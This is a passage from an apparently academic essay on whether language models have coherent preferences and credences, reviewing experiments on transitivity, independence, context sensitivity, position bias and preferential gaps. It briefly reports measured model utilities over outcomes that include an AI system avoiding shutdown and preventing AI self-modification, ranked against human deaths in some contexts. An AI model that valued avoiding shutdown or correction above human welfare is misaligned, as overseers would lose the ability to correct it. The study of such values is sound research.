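They add that a model's other behaviour provides little evidence, because models don't plan far ahead and have no robust ways of changing the world. They recommend looking inside the network for representations of truth instead, and propose standards for these representations. Friedman and Duede (2026) disagree in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They consider methods that match internal states to beliefs and desires too fragile, and think interpretation should start from behaviour.

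The third step matters less than it seems to, because a bettor has to prefer some outcome but doesn't have to receive anything herself. People play poker for charity, and we could offer to give a school a library if a model wins its bet. The argument therefore depends on a broader version of the fourth step, which is that it is unclear whether a model cares about anything we could offer.

Training by reward is one way to avoid this problem. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or a program rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rated answers more likely. A developer could use the Brier score as the rating. Training would then push the model's stated probabilities towards the values that score best on average, without the model receiving anything or having to care about anything. So scoring rules can improve a model's reports even if the third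 and fourth steps are true.

But this doesn't give us a preference. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves distinguish what training rewards from how a system works, so a model that earns high scores need not want them. We would only have a model that states better probabilities. Buchanan and Foster provide more relevant evidence. They fine-tuned a model, which means training it further for a specific purpose, towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then closely matched those levels. Developers can apparently give a model a disposition to choose as a particular utility function requires, which is all a representation theorem needs from an agent's attitude to money. The experiment doesn't show how far the disposition extends beyond hypothetical investments.

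Agents are a bigger problem for the argument. Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 description of what models can do is out of date. Buchanan and Foster cite work in which language models negotiate for people and advise households on saving. An agent also has something to gain other than money, which is completing its task. Suppose a programming agent has to find a fault and has time to search only one of two files, the parser or the database code. It succeeds if the fault is in the file it searches. The prize is the same either way, as it was when Savage offered a dollar for picking a good egg, so the choice suggests which file the agent thinks is more likely to contain the fault.

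The agent must be disposed to finish the task, and the two searches must take equal effort. The agent also must not habitually open whichever file comes first in the list, which we can check by reversing the list. We can then ask the same model which file it *would* search and compare its answer with what it does. When a chat model chooses between imaginary gifts to a school, we have no real choice to compare its answer with.

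The payment objection is a good reason to distrust a bet that offers a chatbot $100, but it doesn't rule out bets whose prize is something the system reliably works towards.

### Whose preferences they would be

We might attribute a preference to the network, to the assistant persona, or to whatever we are talking to in one particular conversation. The network is a fixed set of numbers that turns any prompt into token probabilities. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that this agent is best understood as belonging to one conversation's thread of memory, not as the abstract model or the hardware.

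The choice matters because the same network can rank the same options differently in different settings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's preferences depend on *deployment context*, the task it is working on when it chooses. They collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question appeared on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering A or B, and every pair appeared in both orders.

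In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B the least, with 15. On Llama-3.3-70B, they also reworded the questions and changed the temperature. Rewording made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons and temperature in 5%, compared with 37% for context.

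The other experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and an AI system avoiding a shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a utility to each outcome separately for each context. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

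The trade-offs between outcomes changed more across contexts than their ranking did. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and took the ratio of two outcomes' utilities as their exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, while the typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. These ratios become unstable when a utility is close to zero. The changes in rank are better evidence that context matters, because they don't depend on where we put the zero.

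It isn't clear that the models' preferences changed. A speechwriter who praises different countries for different clients may have the same opinions throughout. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects. Context even affected answers to factual questions, such as which country has a higher life expectancy. On the two objective traits, 31% of comparisons were significant. This suggests that some of the effect comes from how models write for different readers.

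Asking questions without a context doesn't give us a single preference ordering for the network. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question behaved like another context, and in the experiment on utilities it was the second most unusual of the five. Attributing the ordering to the persona instead doesn't help much, because none of the prompts assigned the model a persona other than the assistant. The video blog prompt did, however, require it to write in the user's voice.

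A conversation is a more promising candidate. Gu and colleagues warn that a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers in the same chat. They treat this consistency as contamination and start a new chat for every question, but on Chalmers's view it could be part of what gives a conversation its own quasi-desires. An experimenter can measure a conversation's preferences in a way that isn't possible with a person, by saving the text up to some point, making hundreds of copies, and asking one question in each. Every copy then starts in the same state, and the answers can't influence one another.

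The experimenter must elicit all the preferences used in a derivation in the same context. Suppose a noticeboard has a utility of 0 and a library has a utility of 1, and a set of microscopes has a utility of 0.6 when the model is asked bare questions and 0.75 when it is writing a news article. While writing the article, the model is indifferent between the microscopes and "a library if Lima is further south than Darwin, a noticeboard if not". Its credence that Lima is further south is 0.75 in that context, but an experimenter who used the utilities from the bare questions would record 0.6.

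### Acts given as descriptions

The preferences are between descriptions, whoever has them. Savage's acts are functions from states to outcomes, but a language model receives only text describing acts. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) prove a representation theorem for an agent that ranks descriptions directly. The proof constructs the states and outcomes from the agent's language, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify them.

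The language has finitely many basic propositions, and we can form longer ones with "and", "or" and "not". The simplest acts are doing nothing and do(φ), which means "make the proposition φ true". We can combine acts into "if ψ then α else β" and "α; β", which means "do α, then β". Programming agents already work with plans of this form, such as "run the tests; if they pass, publish the update, else restore the old version".

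An act's description leaves a lot open about its result. In Bjorndahl and Halpern's example, setting the minimum wage at $15 might lead businesses to close or automate, or more people to move to the area. The theorem therefore includes a *selection function*, which specifies, for each starting state, the state that the agent takes the act to bring about. If a model assumes that there is a swimming pool when we offer it a refreshing swim in the desert, that assumption now belongs in the selection function.

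Apart from completeness and transitivity, the theorem needs only one axiom, *cancellation*. It applies to two equally long lists of acts, X and Y, if in every starting state the acts in X would do the same things as the acts in Y, counting repeats but ignoring order. If every act in X except the last is at least as good as the act in the same position in Y, then the last act in Y must be at least as good as the last act in X.

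| | If Lima is further south | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| X1: library if Lima is further south, noticeboard if not | library | noticeboard |
| X2: noticeboard if Lima is further south, library if not | noticeboard | library |
| Y1: library either way | library | library |
| Y2: noticeboard either way | noticeboard | noticeboard |

Both lists provide one library and one noticeboard in each column. So if a model ranks X1 at least as high as Y1, it must rank Y2 at least as high as X2. Otherwise list X would rank above list Y even though both provide the same gifts.

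Cancellation is a strong axiom that requires the agent to be indifferent between logically equivalent descriptions. A model violates it if it values a gamble differently when the gamble's clauses are listed in reverse order. Bjorndahl and Halpern admit that the axiom isn't particularly intuitive, and hope to break it down into simpler ones.

If the axiom holds, there are states, a selection function, a credence function and a utility function such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The states also serve as the outcomes, because the same language describes both the conditions of an act and its effects. But the theorem doesn't establish that this representation is unique, and its proof doesn't measure credences. The proof first assigns a number to what each act does under each combination of basic truths. It then gives every possible starting state the same probability and chooses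 utilities that reproduce those numbers. Every basic proposition therefore has a credence of one half in the resulting representation. If "Lima is further south than Darwin" is a basic proposition, its credence is 0.5 even for a model that would choose a bet on it over almost any other.

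## How coherent the measured preferences of language models are

Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem, like the others, applies only to an agent whose choices satisfy its axioms. Researchers had begun to check whether language models satisfy such axioms by 2023, when Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a set of budget problems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept in *Utility Engineering* that models can choose rationally in small tasks of this kind, and ask whether a single utility function could account for a model's choices across a much wider range of outcomes.

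### One utility scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times at a temperature of 1 and presented each pair in both orders.

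Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. To save queries, a program repeatedly picked new pairs that looked close in value and contained outcomes it had rarely compared. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a fixed mean. If the utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

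P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a library has a mean utility of 1 and a noticeboard 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the library with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

The formula can fail to fit a model's answers because the means put all the outcomes in a single order. If a model usually picks a library over a noticeboard, a noticeboard over a mug and a mug over a library, no choice of means will reproduce its answers. Mazeika and colleagues checked how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, with capability measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

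They also tested transitivity directly by drawing three outcomes at random and estimating the chance that the model's pairwise choices among them would form a cycle. Choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate was below 1% for the largest models.

This is good evidence that large models' choices have an overall order, but the rate of cycles also depends partly on how reliably a model picks the option it ranks higher. A model with a perfectly transitive ranking that picks the better option in each pair 90% of the time will still produce a cycle in 9% of triples. If it picks the better option 99% of the time, the rate falls to about 1%. The higher rates in smaller models may therefore come from noise around a transitive ranking, or from indifference, which violates no axiom. A model can also order many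 of the triples without having subtle preferences, for example an asteroid impact, a gift of $10 and a gift of $500,000.

Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness and found that more capable models were more decisive. But a complete ordering can contain ties, and Savage's version of completeness requires far more than decisiveness about 500 outcomes.

Next they tested whether models value lotteries at their expected utility. They treated a lottery such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" as an option, measured its utility from the model's choices, and compared this with the average utility of the two prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries to define distances between utilities, so in their theory the two numbers must be equal. In this test, the distances come from how often a model picks one outcome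 over another, so the resulting scale may not predict choices between lotteries.

A further test did not state the probabilities of the outcomes. The utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to a probability-weighted average of the utilities of wins by particular candidates, as Jeffrey's rule for desirability requires. The gap between the two tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation about −0.68). Because the result also depends on the probabilities used as weights, it is not a test of preferences alone.

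Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Utilities fitted to forced choices therefore often predict what these models write when they can answer freely, but the predictions are also often wrong.

### Improving an option step by step

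A utility function can fit many sets of choices without predicting how the agent will choose next. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore examines what happens when an option improves. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A, transitivity requires it to prefer the improved version to B.

They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which gave a *ladder* of seven steps from worst to best. For example, a ladder might vary a generator's quality from poor to excellent. To check each ladder, they tested whether GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the right order when they were shuffled. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed these checks and one other.

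Ajayi and colleagues compared each step with the same 30 outside statements. They ran each comparison 20 times at a temperature of 0, with half the trials in each order. This required about 420,000 choices for each of 16 model configurations. For every ladder and outside statement, they plotted how often the model chose each of the seven steps. A curve passed if it never fell. On average, 59.5% of curves passed.

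| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so misunderstanding the ladders doesn't explain the failures.

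However, the test is severe, because a curve fails if it falls even slightly at any of its six steps. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the curve falls at about 8% of steps. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, the figure would be less than 4%.

A dip can also occur without a cycle. If a model chooses step 4 over an outside statement 95% of the time and step 5 only 90% of the time, it still prefers both steps to the statement. A cycle in its usual choices requires the rate to fall from above one half to below it. Smaller dips are even consistent with the Thurstonian model. Suppose the outside statement's utility has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, step 4's has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and step 5's has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.5. The model then chooses step 4 over the statement 84% of the time and step 5 only 80% of the time, although it usually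 chooses step 5 over step 4.

In another respect the test is too lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate in the table, but its average curve is notably flat. Only 58.0% of its curves with reasoning show a statistically significant upward trend, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which has the lowest pass rate. Some flat curves are reasonable, because no version of a modest benefit should beat an enormous one. But the pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model ranked the steps consistently or whether the steps had little effect on its choices.

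The experiment doesn't refute the claim that models have preferences. Ajayi and colleagues found that knowing the step helps to predict held-out choices. When a trial that the ladder statement won was compared with one that it lost, their fitted model gave the higher probability to the trial it won 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps.

The results count against the idea that coherence reliably increases with capability. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, passed on 60.0% of curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

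They also found large differences between topics. Reasoning models' curves passed 89% of the time for life and species but only 39% of the time for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the first topic had only four ladders and the second only three, so a few badly written statements could produce much of the difference.

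The results of the two experiments are compatible if models rank very different outcomes reliably and similar ones unreliably. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot, while neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only a little. Unreliable rankings of similar outcomes would make credences harder to derive, because Ramsey's method relies on finding exact ties, and Savage's method narrows down a credence by comparing bets that are increasingly close in value.

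### Testing the axioms one at a time

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on several model families. The models could answer "Indifferent" as well as "A" or "B".

- **Completeness.** A model chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then answered the same question with the options reversed. It violated the axiom if its answer depended on the order or if it said that it couldn't compare them.
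- **Transitivity.** A model compared every pair in a set of three. In one set, it could tell a lie that saves a life, stay silent and let the person die, or tell the truth with the same result.
- **Continuity.** A model chose between $20 for certain and a lottery that paid $30 with some chance and $10 otherwise. The chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the model should have switched to the lottery just once.
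- **Independence.** A model chose between $30 and $20, and then between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Its preference should have stayed the same.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic settings has no sound basis.

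The improvement is easier to interpret for the first two axioms than for the others. In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told models to maximize their monetary gain, because they needed to know in advance which lottery was better. A model can then pass by following the instruction and doing the arithmetic. The lottery in the continuity test is worth $20 on average when the chance of $30 is 50%, so a model that calculates correctly switches once. Passing shows that the model can maximize expected value when asked, but not whether it has preferences of its own that satisfy independence.

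A model's written reasoning does not always determine its choice, either. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, the model wrote that it had no preferences, couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without reasoning. Seven had open weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Buchanan and Foster described each investment by its expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation, from 10% to 55%, and didn't tell the models what to maximize. They presented every pair of investments in both orders and removed the effect of position before scoring most of the tests.

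All twelve models passed every test of *monotonicity*, which required them to favour an investment with a higher expected return and less risk. Each open-weight model answered 680 such prompts. None of the theorems requires this preference, because someone who enjoys risk can satisfy the expected utility axioms and still choose the riskier investment.

The transitivity test used 1,080 prompts for each open-weight model. Buchanan and Foster scored a triple only if the first two comparisons formed a chain, such as a over b and b over c, and then checked whether the model preferred a to c. Choosing at random would score 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, and every other model scored at least 0.957. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, made no errors.

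Every model also passed the continuity test. Buchanan and Foster gradually changed an investment from one that a model ranked below a reference investment to one that it ranked above, and checked whether the preference reversed. Their result shows that the preference reversed between two of the tested points. A sudden jump from strong dislike to strong preference would also have passed, so the result doesn't show that the model would ever be close to indifferent.

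### Adding a third option

Models did much worse on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This condition, von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and Savage's sure-thing principle concern different changes to a choice, although the first two have similar names and both sound like the third.

| Condition | What the experimenter changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
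| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adds a third option to the menu | The odds of choosing the first option over the second |
| Sure-thing principle | Replaces an outcome that two acts share in some states | Which act the agent prefers |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern independence | Mixes the same third lottery into both lotteries | Which lottery the agent prefers |

Suppose a model usually prefers a library to a set of microscopes, and we add a broken chair as a third option. Its odds of choosing the library over the microscopes should not change. If they do, the model hasn't violated the sure-thing principle, because the choice involves no states of the world. Buchanan and Foster's experiment could not have tested that principle either, because it described investments only by their return and level of risk, without any states.

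They added an investment with a lower return and more risk than both of the others. If the log of the odds between the original two changed by D, the score was

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

which is 1 if the odds stay the same. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.920 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. A score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15, which would turn an even choice into one where the model picks the same option 94% of the time.

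The theorems in the earlier sections start from comparisons between two options, so they don't cover larger menus. A model could therefore fail this test and still have pairwise preferences that satisfy every axiom. The failure is a bigger problem for Buchanan and Foster's assumption that a gap between scores reflects a fixed difference in utility, which their own measurements rely on. An experimenter who wants to use the strength of a model's preferences should at least keep every menu to two options.

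### Position and wording

Buchanan and Foster also gave the models pairs of identical investments labelled A and B. An unbiased model would choose each label equally often and score 1, while a model that always chose the same label would score 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.000. The least biased was Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.836. Most of the open-weight models favoured the first option.

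This is harmless for someone managing money, because either answer leads to the same investment. It matters more to someone looking for ties, because a model whose bias outweighs its preference may pick whichever option is labeled A in both orders, and counting its choices would then show a tie where the model has a preference. Buchanan and Foster can still recover the preference from the scores by taking half the difference between A's leads in the two orders, which cancels the bias.

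Mazeika and colleagues explain position bias more favourably. They argue that it is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to choose "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". As evidence, they report that utilities fit the choices much better if we average the choices over both orders of the outcomes, which turns "always A" into an even split.

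The better fit is not strong evidence for this explanation, because averaging would remove a constant bias towards one letter whatever its cause. Tak and colleagues' format offers a better test because it lets a model say that it is indifferent, so an answer that changes with the order of the options looks like an inconsistency. They count such answers as violations of completeness, while Mazeika and colleagues would record the same behaviour in a forced choice as a legitimate tie.

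Wording has a smaller effect on the overall ranking. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini again after translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the instruction, replacing "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", or placing the questions after long passages of computer code. In every case the new utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

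Two rankings can be strongly correlated and still differ in many details. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, the overall order barely changed between deployment contexts, yet most outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. Such changes probably don't matter for finding out whether a model values human lives above kayaks, but they do matter for measuring a credence to within a few hundredths, because the final step of Ramsey's method depends on the exact position of a sure gift on the scale.

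### Prospect theory and ambiguity

The theorems assume that an agent weights each utility by its probability. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p). It also allows losses to count for more than equal gains. Tak and colleagues used a common formula for the weight,

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

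and assumed that a gain of x dollars has a utility of x^ρ. If α, β and ρ are all 1, the agent simply maximizes expected money. If α is 0.65 and β is 1, a 10% chance has a weight of about 0.18 and a 90% chance has a weight of about 0.79, which is roughly the pattern that psychologists find in people.

A distortion like this would make the derived credences wrong. If a model has a credence of 0.1 in an event but gives it a weight of 0.18, an experimenter who assumes expected utility will derive a credence of 0.18.

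Tak and colleagues fitted these formulas to Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning on and no instruction to maximize anything, it barely distorted probabilities, and ρ was close to 1. When it could accept or refuse 50-50 gambles between a gain and a loss, it weighted losses hardly more than gains. Its choices were much closer to maximizing expected value than a typical person's are.

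Buchanan and Foster, by contrast, found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse. The two results are compatible, because the models and tasks were different and an expected utility maximizer can be either risk-averse or risk-neutral. But an experimenter can't assume that a model's utility is proportional to money just because one reasoning model behaved that way.

The prompt can also change these attitudes drastically. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as a frightened person, it never chose to gamble, even at the most favourable odds they tested. Such prompts also made the model satisfy the four axioms slightly less often. A frightened agent can have coherent preferences, so the prompts may mainly replace one set of preferences with another, though the small reduction suggests some loss of coherence as well.

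In another test, Qwen3-4B gave a lower price when selling an object than when buying it. People typically ask more for an object than they would pay for it. A person who asks too much only misses some sales, but an agent that buys a mug at $10 and sells it back at $8 loses $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful might make them reluctant to charge a high price.

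The result that matters most for credences is about ambiguity. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. With reasoning on, the model almost always chose the bet with the known chance.

A single choice of this kind is consistent with Savage's postulates. If the unknown bet pays when a red ball comes out of an urn of red and black balls, the model may have a credence in red below one half. We should then offer the same choice with black as the winning colour. If the model again prefers the known chance, its credence in black would also have to be below one half, but then the two credences could not add up to 1, as they must. The description of the urn favours neither colour, so we should expect most models that avoid the bet on red to avoid the bet on black too.

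Qwen3-4B therefore came close to maximizing expected value when the probabilities were stated, but probably chose like Ellsberg's subjects when they weren't. Only choices without stated probabilities can reveal its credences.

### Whether larger models and reasoning help

Buchanan and Foster's results let us compare smaller and larger models from the same developer. (The two Claude models also come from different versions.)

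| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Adding a third option | Identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 | 0.014 and 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 | 0.836 and 0.269 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 | 0.008 and 0.009 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 and 1.000 | 0.498 and 0.503 | 0.072 and 0.000 |

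The larger model is at least as transitive as the smaller one in every row, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding about cycles. On the other two tests, the larger model mostly does worse or about the same.

Part of the decline may arise because larger models often have bigger gaps between their token scores, so a bias that is small relative to their preferences can still change the odds a great deal. We can roughly correct for this by dividing the change in log odds by the effect of one percentage point of expected return. For Qwen 3, the third option then shifts the comparison by the equivalent of about 2.4 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. For Llama 3.1, the shift is about 4.1 points in the smaller model and 3.0 in the larger. These figures are approximate because they come from average scores, but they suggest that the larger models are about as stable as the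 smaller ones.

The evidence that reasoning helps is more consistent. Tak and colleagues found an improvement in every model family they tested, and Ajayi and colleagues found improvements in five of the six models they ran with and without reasoning. The exception was GLM-4.5 Hybrid, whose pass rate fell by almost nine points. Reasoning helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most, raising its pass rate by 33 points, compared with 17 for the largest.

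Transitivity is the best-supported axiom, provided the options are far enough apart. Continuity and independence have weaker support because the tests either couldn't detect a jump or included instructions on what to maximize. None of the four experiments tested the sure-thing principle with a full set of Ellsberg's bets. The only relevant result suggests that one small model violated the principle, even when it reasoned.

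None of the four experiments gave its questions to human participants, so it is hard to say whether people would do better. But people are not perfectly consistent. In Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment, few participants made choices that any utility function could explain exactly.

Newer models may also behave differently. Mazeika and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and Buchanan and Foster excluded reasoning models. Ajayi and colleagues tested the most recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but their ladders contain no gambles. None of these researchers gave a large reasoning model bets on events with unknown probabilities, the choices from which credences would be derived.

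## Whether the ordering is rich enough for the theorems

Even a model whose choices never conflicted might have no definite credences. Konek gives the example of a game show with a car behind one of three doors. You think the car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and more likely to be behind b than c, and you have no other opinions about where it is. Your opinions are consistent, but they fit both credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and credences of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. You should prefer a bet on "b or c" to a bet on a if you have the first set of credences, and the reverse if you have the second.

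An ordering is coherent if its comparisons don't conflict, and rich if it contains enough of them. The structural axioms require richness, which a language model's ordering could lack in several ways.

### What a model would have to rank

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank any two acts. In one sense a language model does this better than a person. The network determines a probability for every token after every prompt it can accept. So for any two acts we can describe, there is a fact about which the model would pick more often, even if nobody ever asks it to choose.

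However, most acts cannot be described in a prompt. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens (about 131,000) and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. It can then receive roughly 2 to the power of 17 million prompts. A series of 25 coin tosses has about 33.6 million possible outcomes, and a bet with a single prize may pay or not pay on each outcome. There are therefore about 2 to the power of 33.6 million such bets, so nearly all of them cannot be described in a prompt.

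Savage's sixth postulate also requires events that we can divide as finely as we like. Coin tosses can supply these. No experiment could show that a model violates the postulate, because if 40 tosses are not enough, 41 might be. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that continuity axioms have no content for a finite collection of options.

A model could still violate the ordering axiom by ignoring very small chances. Twenty coin tosses have about a million possible sequences. Suppose a model is indifferent between any bet on these sequences and the same bet with one more winning sequence. Transitivity then requires it to be indifferent between a bet that never pays and a bet that always pays. If it prefers the second, as it should, it violates the axiom.

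No speaker could express every proposition in Bolker's atomless algebra. It contains more propositions than there are whole numbers, while a language has at most as many sentences as there are whole numbers, even if its sentences can be any finite length.

Measuring a credence requires only a tiny fraction of the preferences that the theorems demand. Nora, who was expecting a parcel, had to make only four choices, all easy to describe. For practical purposes, we need to know whether a model has a preference in each comparison that a measurement uses.

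### Ties and gaps

If an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, its ordering has a gap. Mazeika and colleagues mention such *preferential gaps*, but in their forced choices a model with a gap still had to answer with the letter of one option. If it picked each option half the time, its answers would look like indifference, and if the wording led it to pick one option more often, they would look like a preference.

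A decisive model could still have gaps in its preferences, because it could pick firmly but arbitrarily. They treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but acknowledge that it leaves unclear whether the preferences are coherent or random.

In Tak and colleagues' completeness test, a model failed if it said that it couldn't compare the options, so passing depended partly on keeping to the answers in the prompt. When they asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, it reasoned that the answer depended on an interest rate it didn't have, wrote several times that it wasn't sure, and answered "Indifferent". This looks more like the lack of a preference ranking than a judgment that the options are equally good. Savage's completeness requirement also covers all the pairs of acts that neither experiment offered.

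Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one. Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. When given 3,000 concrete dilemmas with the same options, some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly chose a side.

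A neutral answer doesn't prove a gap in the ordering. Asking whether truthfulness matters more than privacy leaves out what is at stake, so someone with a complete ranking of specific outcomes could reasonably reply that it depends. Developers may also have trained the models to avoid taking sides.

Models' comparisons of values are better evidence when the models can give neutral answers and those answers are set aside. When Mahajan and colleagues did this, the resulting ranking of values matched the models' forced choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced answers about values had been close to arbitrary. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices were left to rank the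 values reliably.

A model that has the option to abstain may not use it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) described to models a set of preferences that left two bundles incomparable. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every matching question correctly when the preferences did settle the comparison. Putting the preferences into ordinary language didn't help. The result doesn't directly concern the models' own preferences, but a model that fills gaps in a ranking it has read may also fill gaps in its own.

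### Testing with small improvements

We can tell a tie from a gap by making one option slightly better. Suppose a model seems to have no preference between giving a school a library and giving it a set of microscopes. We then add a shelf of books to the library, and the model prefers the larger library to the original. If the original gifts were tied, transitivity implies that the model also prefers the larger library to the microscopes. If it still has no preference between those two, the original gifts weren't tied.

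The test is harder when choices are noisy. Suppose the model picks the larger library over the original in 95% of trials. If the noise is the same in every comparison and the original library ties with the microscopes, the larger library should also beat the microscopes in 95% of trials. A rate that stays near 50% suggests a gap in the ordering, but the second comparison may also be noisier, because a library and a set of microscopes are harder to compare than two libraries that differ by one shelf.

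If noise is the explanation, the rate should rise a little, perhaps to 52%, and we would need about 2,500 trials for that difference to reach two standard errors. Continuing to improve the library is easier than running that many trials. The rate should climb steadily under a noisy tie, but could stay flat through several improvements under a gap.

Ajayi and colleagues' seven-step ladders come close to this test, but a flat curve suggests a gap only if it stays near one half.

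Beliefs can have gaps as well. Konek says he has no opinion on whether copper is more likely to cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than nickel is to cost over £3, and he doesn't consider them equally likely either. If we offered him the same prize for either event, lowering copper's threshold to £1.99 would improve the copper bet, but he probably still wouldn't prefer one bet to the other.

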